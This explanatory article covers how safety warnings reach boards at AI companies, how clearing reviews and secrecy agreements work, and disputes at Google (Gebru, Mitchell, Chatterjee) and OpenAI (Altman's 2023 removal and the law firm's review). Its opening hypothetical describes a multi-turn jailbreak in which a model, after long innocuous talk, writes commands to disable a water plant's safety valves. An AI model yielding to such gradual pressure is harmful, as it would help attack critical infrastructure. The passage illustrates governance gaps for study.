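# Removing safety staff and suppressing review findings at AI companies: boards, internal reviews and non-disclosure agreements

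## Safety staff, boards, reviews and secrecy agreements: the basic terms

Companies that build AI systems employ safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm those systems could do. Some attack unreleased models to see what dangerous help the models will give. Others design the tests a model has to pass before release. A safety warning is a report from staff to managers, executives or directors that a system or practice is dangerous. The people who receive these warnings are often also responsible for launch dates and revenue. Since 2020, staff and management have clashed over such warnings at Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and elsewhere, and in most of these disputes the two sides still disagree about the facts.

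### The route of a warning

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds nine days before a launch that a new model refuses a direct request for help in attacking a water-treatment plant. But after about forty messages of ordinary talk about pump maintenance, it writes working commands for switching off the plant's safety valves. The model has passed the company's standard test, which uses short conversations. The tester writes a two-page memo asking for a delay.

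The tester can report concerns but cannot stop the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) lets any employee raise a concern about a breach of the policy or about how the company carries it out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy. Anthropic's channel is a poor fit for the memo, which is not about a breach, since everyone ran the test they were supposed to run. The memo would probably go through a manager, as usual, to whichever group reviews launches.

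OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a staff group that reviews test results and planned safeguards and advises executives before a release. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones, but it cannot block anything. Under OpenAI's safety framework, leadership may decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

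The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to hold the model back or accept the remaining risk and launch it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Launching despite a safety warning is called an override. An override is not misconduct in itself, because someone has to decide and testers are sometimes wrong.

A board of directors can reverse the executives' decisions if it finds out in time. At OpenAI, a committee of directors called the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions. According to an OpenAI update on its safety practices, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and it can demand reports and order a different course. At Anthropic, the executives approve a risk report and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight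 body. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other developers' systems already pose. Directors also have legal duties of oversight, but at the invented company they would learn of the memo only if an executive passed it on or the tester wrote to them directly.

These rules are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still referred to the 2025 text on who decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, with the board committee overseeing the decisions.

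A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at work to managers, a regulator or the public, so the tester's memo already counts as whistleblowing in this broad sense. Legal protection is narrower. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, it tends to depend on whether the disclosure concerns a topic the law covers and goes through an accepted channel. A tester who posts the transcript online may be disclosing a covered topic but not using an accepted channel.

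Regulators' powers vary by jurisdiction. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that providers of the most advanced models restrict, withdraw or recall them, and to fine those providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a further stage in which the company offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding. With this many steps, the Commission is unlikely to stop a launch that is nine days away.

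In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 for a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Agencies may not turn the scheme into mandatory licensing, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government also has stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a model already on public release, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Journalists and the public have no such powers and can only put pressure on those who do.

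### Where the warning can fail

The memo may never leave the tester's team. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries. At least 13 had feared retaliation, which in its legal sense means punishing an employee for a report that the law protects. At least 14 had faced social pressure against speaking, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act. The study leaves out colleagues who kept quiet, so its counts don't show how often a warning stops at this stage.

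Managers have reasons to avoid putting a warning in writing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on groups that behave dishonestly when their members share a reward. A launch or a rising company valuation is such a reward. A record that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond may also help to prove negligence later.

If the memo does reach the chief executive, the executive may reject it. This failure is the easiest to see afterwards, because the record shows who made the decision and when. People then argue about what the executive had read and whether the tester was right.

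In a subtler case, the executive asks for a check, and the checkers rerun the standard test, which the model passes again. Their report is accurate but irrelevant, because the tester never disputed the result for short conversations.

A tester who resigns or loses their job may take with them the best knowledge of how to reproduce the fault. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67%, on a loose definition that includes harassment, and 20 to 30% unjustly lost their jobs. Those rates come from famous cases in which people eventually listened to the whistleblower, so they may not hold for an unknown tester. Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Research on less famous cases also finds this shift from internal to external reporting. A leak that looks disloyal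 may therefore come from someone who first reported the problem to a manager.

The remaining obstacle is a secrecy agreement. A tester who has left the company and still thinks the model is dangerous may have promised in writing not to say so.

### Five questions for a clearing review

A clearing review is one whose conclusion allows a company to release a system or keep a manager in their job. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends partly on who commissioned the review, what questions the reviewers had to answer, what standard they applied, what evidence they saw, and who controls publication.

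Reviewers appointed by the person they are reviewing have a reason to be lenient. One remedy is internal audit, a standing function that checks a company's controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could build one. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) acknowledges that senior management can capture the auditors. Companies can also use an outside reviewer, an organisation such as METR or Apollo Research that examines their models or safety work, though someone still has to choose it. For external reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve the choice.

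Gomez and colleagues distinguish between reviews of the model, the surrounding systems and governance. In the case of the water-plant memo, reviewers of the model would test whether it refuses under sustained pressure. Reviewers of the surrounding systems would ask whether monitoring would catch a user who got through, and reviewers of governance would ask what happened to the memo. A good result at one level doesn't establish that the others are sound. Anthropic acknowledges that its roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own policy will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Similarly, a report on a manager may address only whether the manager broke the law, or only whether the manager was honest with the board.

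The standard defines what counts as passing, and a company can change it. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. A system could therefore pass after an adjustment with the same test results that would have failed it before.

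A reviewer can confirm from the safety policy and the organisation chart that a route for warnings exists, but needs interviews, incident records and system logs to learn whether anyone used it and what happened next. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that employees bound by confidentiality agreements may fear that interviews with an outside reviewer would breach them. Gomez and colleagues warn that findings about a model's behaviour quickly become outdated because attackers keep inventing new methods.

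Companies often redact reports, meaning they remove passages before publication. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its results, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in its risk reports, and it lets outside reviewers publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. When a company releases only a review's conclusion, readers usually cannot answer the other four questions.

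### What employees sign

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal specified information. A severance agreement gives a departing employee money or other benefits in exchange for promises. A settlement agreement ends a legal claim, often for money, and often includes an NDA. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, usually included in one of the other documents. The wording below is invented.

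| Document or clause | When it comes up | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| NDA on hiring | At the start of the job | "I will not reveal the company's unpublished research, test results or plans to anyone outside it, now or after I leave." |
| Severance agreement | On leaving | "The company will pay me four months' salary, and in return I give up any legal claim against it." |
| Settlement agreement | To end a dispute | "The company will pay me $200,000 without admitting fault, and I will withdraw my claim and keep these terms secret." |
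| Non-disparagement clause | Usually on leaving or settling | "I will not say or write anything that could harm the reputation of the company, its products or its managers." |

The NDA stops the tester from publishing the transcript. The non-disparagement clause stops the tester from saying "I think they launched too early", which the NDA may not cover because it reveals no secret. The clause may apply even if the criticism is true, since many courts have held that a true statement can disparage, according to the law firm Ogletree. Some non-disparagement clauses bind both sides, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

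People sign these agreements for the money. Amy Spurling, who runs a company selling employee-benefits software, told Fortune (2023) that severance depends on signing and that every release agreement she had seen contained a non-disparagement clause. Employers can spread the payments over time, which helps ensure that the former employee keeps to the agreement, according to another guide on Mondaq. Severance is normally extra money, but vested equity consists of shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned, so a company that lets employees keep it only if they stay silent is threatening to take away past pay.

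According to Legal Choices' *What is a confidentiality clause or agreement?*, a British settlement agreement can bar the employee from telling anyone that it exists. An outsider then cannot tell whether a former employee has no complaint or has promised not to voice one.

The law limits what secrecy agreements can forbid, though the limits vary by country. In Britain, no NDA can prevent whistleblowing, according to *Using non-disclosure agreements*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. In one of its examples, a worker under an NDA may lawfully blow the whistle over the employer's emissions data, but the employer can sue if the worker then sells that data to a competitor. In another, a hotel worker whose NDA forbids discussing "anything" that happens there is sexually harassed and feels unable to report it, although the law allows the report. Broad wording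 can silence people even where a court would never enforce it. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to forbid them from disclosing that a non-disparagement clause exists.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Because of these agreements, and because companies guard their records, accounts of real disputes rest on evidence of very uneven quality.

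A company's admission is strong evidence for exactly what it concedes, since companies rarely volunteer facts that hurt them. But lawyers choose the words, and a company that says "We received the memo" has not conceded that anyone read the memo or that the memo was right.

Documents written at the time of events are not distorted by later memory. A tester's memo, for example, would prove what the tester warned about and when, but not that the fault was real. Parties in a lawsuit also choose which documents to show. A published policy proves what a company promised, but other evidence is needed to establish whether staff kept the promise.

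A court's finding of fact after a trial deserves the most weight, because both sides have had the chance to test the evidence. A US judge who refuses to dismiss a case at the outset has decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. Emergency orders rest on a partial hearing. A settlement usually ends the case without any finding.

Someone who makes a sworn allegation, in testimony or a signed declaration, can be prosecuted for lying. This discourages fabrication, but does much less to prevent honest mistakes or one-sided accounts. An ordinary US civil complaint is signed by a lawyer but usually not sworn, and is best read as one side's case. A company spokesperson's denial is also unsworn.

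Anonymous reports are the hardest to weigh. A good newspaper knows who its source is and may have seen supporting documents, but readers cannot judge the source's knowledge or motives. Two sources with independent knowledge are much stronger evidence than two who heard the story from the same colleague. Beri and Baker had a similar problem with their 30 cases, so they looked for first-hand interviews and established news outlets, compared what each party stood to gain, and left an entry blank when they could not be confident of it.

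## Google, 2020 to 2022: research review and the removal of its ethics leads

Google checks its scientists' papers before they go to a journal or conference. These checks can catch errors and protect trade secrets, but managers can also use them to keep a warning from the public. Between December 2020 and March 2022, Google parted with three researchers after disputes linked to research review. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. The third, Satrajit Chatterjee, was an engineering manager who had challenged a Google paper on chip design.

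### The paper on language models

In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, decided to write about the ethics of large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew together earlier research on the risks and reported no new experiments.

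MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft. It cited a 2019 study which estimated that one training run of BERT produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco, and that building a model by automatically testing many designs produced 626,155 pounds. The authors also argued that nobody could properly check such large collections of training text for racist or sexist material, and that the money spent on these models might be better spent on systems that understand language. They also warned that fluent text fools people. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

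### The order to retract

Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, told Gebru in October that he would learn from reading the paper, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Vice reported that the authors submitted it for internal review on 7 October and had approval a day later.

In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. Gebru's manager had instructions to read her a document listing the paper's faults but not to send it to her. According to her recollection and notes, the criticisms were that the paper was too bleak and handled topics "casually", and the document included no specific edits. Google later explained that managers had feared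 she would pass their feedback around the company. Gebru replied with six pages and asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia wrote back asking for confirmation that the authors would comply.

On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had settled her team. The same day she emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI lab, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference, and accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the email.

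Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She also cited parts of the list email as conduct unfit for a manager. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says that Google fired her. The emails partly support both accounts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, which it did. But she had proposed to leave later, and Google set an earlier date and cited her conduct as a reason, though an employer doesn't need a reason to accept a resignation.

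### Google's objections to the paper

Dean gave Google's side in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but got the paper a day before its deadline, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group behind earlier staff protests, replied with data on when internal reviews took place. According to Vice, most took place just before a paper's deadline and 41% after it.

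Dean's other complaint was that the authors ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft mentioned some of this research but argued that it fell short. Bender pointed to the breadth of the collaboration behind the paper, which had 128 references, and said she was open to adding more. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that Dean told staff in February 2021 that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He probably meant the 626,155-pound estimate. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source.

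An error of that size would deserve correction, but authors can fix a figure and add references without withdrawing a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had checked his own submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell also co-wrote the paper. After Gebru left, Mitchell ran a script to collect notes from her own work email about incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. The company locked her account in January 2021. The Next Web (2021) quoted a spokesperson saying security systems had detected an account moving thousands of files out of the company.

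Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. In Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she said that day that Google was increasingly punishing her team for trauma the company had caused. Fortune (2021) reported that her union had already voiced concern about retaliation when Google locked her account.

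Google's account and Mitchell's can both be true, because an employee can break a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, and an employer can enforce that rule more readily against a critic. To judge whether that happened here, outsiders would need to see which files Mitchell moved and how Google had treated other staff who moved similar ones. On the day it dismissed her, Google announced internally that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not publish the findings.

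### The "sensitive topics" review

In December 2020, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) revealed a second layer of review, which three employees said had begun that June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google also treated dozens of other subjects as sensitive, including bias in its own services, China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

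Reuters found three papers whose authors the company had asked not to show its technology in a bad light.

| Subject of the paper | In the draft or original wording | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no Google products |
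| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | A statement that the authors used Google Translate, and a separate mention of fixing inaccurate translations |
| Private data that language models repeat from their training text | Possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | No mention of those legal risks |

A senior manager told the first paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the third, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations", and had made him and his co-authors delete references to Google technology. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, and said they had edited the paper thoroughly because it used legal terms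 inaccurately.

### Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

As in Gebru's case, Google decided whether Chatterjee's criticism could be published, though he was not on the safety staff and was warning about exaggerated results rather than danger.

Chip designers place large components, called macros, so that the wiring between them is short and the chip works efficiently. Google used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a score, to train an AI agent to place macros one at a time. In April 2020 its researchers announced that the agent matched or beat human experts in under six hours. *Nature* published a later version of the work, co-authored by Dean, in June 2021.

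Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) gives a detailed account of the dispute that followed, but only from his side. He swore that the complaint was true, though for many passages he swore only that he believed them.

By that account, Chatterjee's team reviewed a comparison in which Google's method beat commercial software on 13 of 20 designs. The wins came from eight versions of the method, which Google's researchers had adapted to particular designs, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs failed to finish, and the researchers counted those runs as losses. Chatterjee feared that Google would mislead its shareholders and a chip-software company with which it was negotiating a cloud contract worth about $120 million.

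In a November 2020 email thread, Eli Collins, a vice president, wrote that he saw no cheating, only excited researchers who had perhaps hyped early results. He also described a sceptical researcher, apparently Chatterjee, as "rationally worried" about overselling. Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for making "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct. Chatterjee alleges that the investigators never asked him about the substance of those claims.

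Chatterjee and colleagues then wrote a rebuttal, *Stronger Baselines*. They found that an academic program produced 26% shorter wiring than Google's method with about 100,000 times less computation. They also tested simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. Six hours of simulated annealing beat Google's method even when the AI agent had already trained for 48 hours on the same designs.

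A committee considered whether Google should publish the rebuttal. Its chair and the vice president who had set it up both reported up to Dean, an author of the paper being rebutted. The committee refused on 23 March 2022, and Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google then dismissed him. His complaint gives the date as 23 May, but he had sued on 6 May, and Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings* puts the dismissal in March.

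Google said the rebuttal did not meet its standards and declined to say why it had dismissed Chatterjee, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*. Anna Goldie, a lead author of the *Nature* paper, said Chatterjee had harassed her and a colleague for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied it.

In court, Google called the affair "a disagreement between scientists". In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the engineer's claims of retaliation and wrongful termination, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had already won dismissal of other claims. The July ruling did not decide the facts, and it is unclear how the case ended. The engineer would not have had to prove fraud to win, because the California law he relied on protects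 employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of the law.

The scientific question is still open too. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested Google's later release, AlphaChip, against a stronger version of simulated annealing and other tools, and published their own data and scripts. They concluded that nobody had yet confirmed the method's pre-training procedure or how well it scales to larger designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but notes that it learns inefficiently from its trials. None of this establishes fraud, since honest researchers can oversell a result, as Collins thought Google's researchers might have done.

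### Suppression or quality control?

Outsiders can judge how Google ran a review without settling who was right about the science. In Google's defense, rejected authors often suspect censorship, and the company did publish plenty of research on AI's harms. Dean counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and Google had earlier approved dozens by Gebru and her co-authors at the company.

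Reviewers who want to improve a paper list its faults and let the authors fix them. Google ordered Gebru to withdraw her paper and gave her criticisms from people she could not identify. The committee that reviewed Chatterjee's paper may have done better, since one of his emails suggests that it wanted more experiments before publication.

A fair review process holds papers that make the company look good to the same rules as critical ones. Chatterjee alleges that the researchers submitted the *Nature* paper without Google's usual approval. Google and Goldie said the changes since the first version did not require full approval.

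The reported changes by lawyers and managers all made Google look better. If they were editing only for accuracy, some changes should have made it look worse, although reporters were more likely to hear about changes that had angered the authors.

The evidence that Google suppressed findings is strongest for the sensitive-topics review, because a manager asked in writing for a positive tone. Quality control is also a poor explanation for the order to withdraw Gebru's paper, though her ultimatum and her email to colleagues may explain why Google removed her so quickly. The evidence on the chip rebuttal is more mixed. Dean's subordinates had a conflict of interest in judging criticism of his paper, but they may still have had sound technical objections.

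### What Google changed

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In February 2021, Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled her exit "with more sensitivity". He also admitted that the sensitive-topics review was confusing and asked a senior research director to clarify its rules. Google promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess each project's risks and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. It tied executives' performance reviews to progress on diversity and put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI and related subjects.

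These changes did not give researchers the right to publish over a manager's objection. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. About a year later, the committee refused to let Chatterjee and his colleagues publish their rebuttal.

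## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the board, the chief executive and the law firm's review

In 2023, complaints from senior executives reached OpenAI's directors, who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. In March 2024, the new board announced the results of a law firm's review and kept him as chief executive.

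### The board's power over Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in any subject) benefits all of humanity.

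Shareholders can usually replace the directors of an ordinary company, but a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said in court in 2026 that a nonprofit's board has a particular responsibility to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's directors did not need investors' permission to remove Altman and did not consult the largest ones beforehand.

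The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

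### The chief scientist's memo

Much of the detail about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers had an interest in discrediting Altman, and OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to harm a rival.

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the independent directors' request, he put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he sent the memo only to the three independent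 directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman, and some of the stories, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo claimed, for example, that Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never checked it with Brad Lightcap, the executive who had apparently told her.

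Murati's own testimony supports the memo's main charge more directly. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, had at times deceived her and others, and had undermined her in her job. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

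Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman and asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman mostly asked the lawyer to point to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations, as Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but a few weeks later he sided with her against Altman.

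### Five days in November

The board's announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board planned for Brockman to step down as chair but stay on as president. He quit in protest.

McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". At a meeting with the board, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. Toner was right in principle, because the directors'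 duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival. But they would have needed to explain why the mission called for letting OpenAI be destroyed, and in public they had complained only of Altman's lack of candour.

Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although her screenshots had helped make their case. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had feared the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

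The board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's lead investor. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated news digest, puts the number of signatories at over 750. Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. In his deposition, he denied worrying about losing his shares in OpenAI, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not say what they had been worth.

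On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair of a new board alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Altman did not immediately regain his seat. He told staff in OpenAI's announcement that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

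The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout these five days, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff, who were ready to follow him to Microsoft.

### What the directors had not heard about safety

The board's public statement did not give safety as a reason for the dismissal. Witnesses and reporters have since described three episodes in which OpenAI or Microsoft allegedly did not tell the board about a release or bypassed a safety check.

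The first was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it without any communication with the board. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which draws on an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's directors, and McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident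 had been "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft first denied the story, with its spokesperson Frank Shaw telling *The New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had. This does not establish whether Altman hid the test from the board. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. If so, OpenAI's best defence is that Microsoft broke the rule, and Altman may have had nothing to disclose at the meeting. Somebody at OpenAI must still have known of the plan in order to advise against it.

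The evidence about Altman himself is stronger for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, probably the joint one. She said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. A section of Sutskever's memo, apparently about the same incident, accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, whom the memo identified as general counsel.

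Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had believed he knew Altman's position, but had only second-hand knowledge of it. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though no new facts had changed his mind. Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her. Her testimony is good evidence that he misled her, but it does not establish that anyone released an unreviewed model.

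Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged this and asked Schizer to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid expert for Musk, at $1,500 an hour, and it was not his role to establish the facts. His reasoning is still sound, because directors who rely on a chief executive to tell them which checks have taken place cannot oversee safety if the answers are false, even when the model is harmless.

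### WilmerHale's review

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee a review of what had happened. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have undone it. But they were not his subordinates, and he was not a director during the review. They also left D'Angelo, who had taken part in the dismissal, off the committee. This was a better arrangement than Google's in the chip dispute, where Jeff Dean's subordinates judged a rebuttal of his paper.

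WilmerHale's task was to examine the events around Altman's dismissal. It looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and at others it discovered on its own. Such a review could establish how Altman had treated the directors, but it would not show whether OpenAI's safety checks worked.

The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, but a law firm hired by a company cannot force anyone to answer questions. OpenAI did not name the witnesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers asked Kwon about the safety board, or whether Murati told them what she later said under oath.

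OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024, but not the full findings. According to the summary, trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. The directors had dismissed Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for him to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

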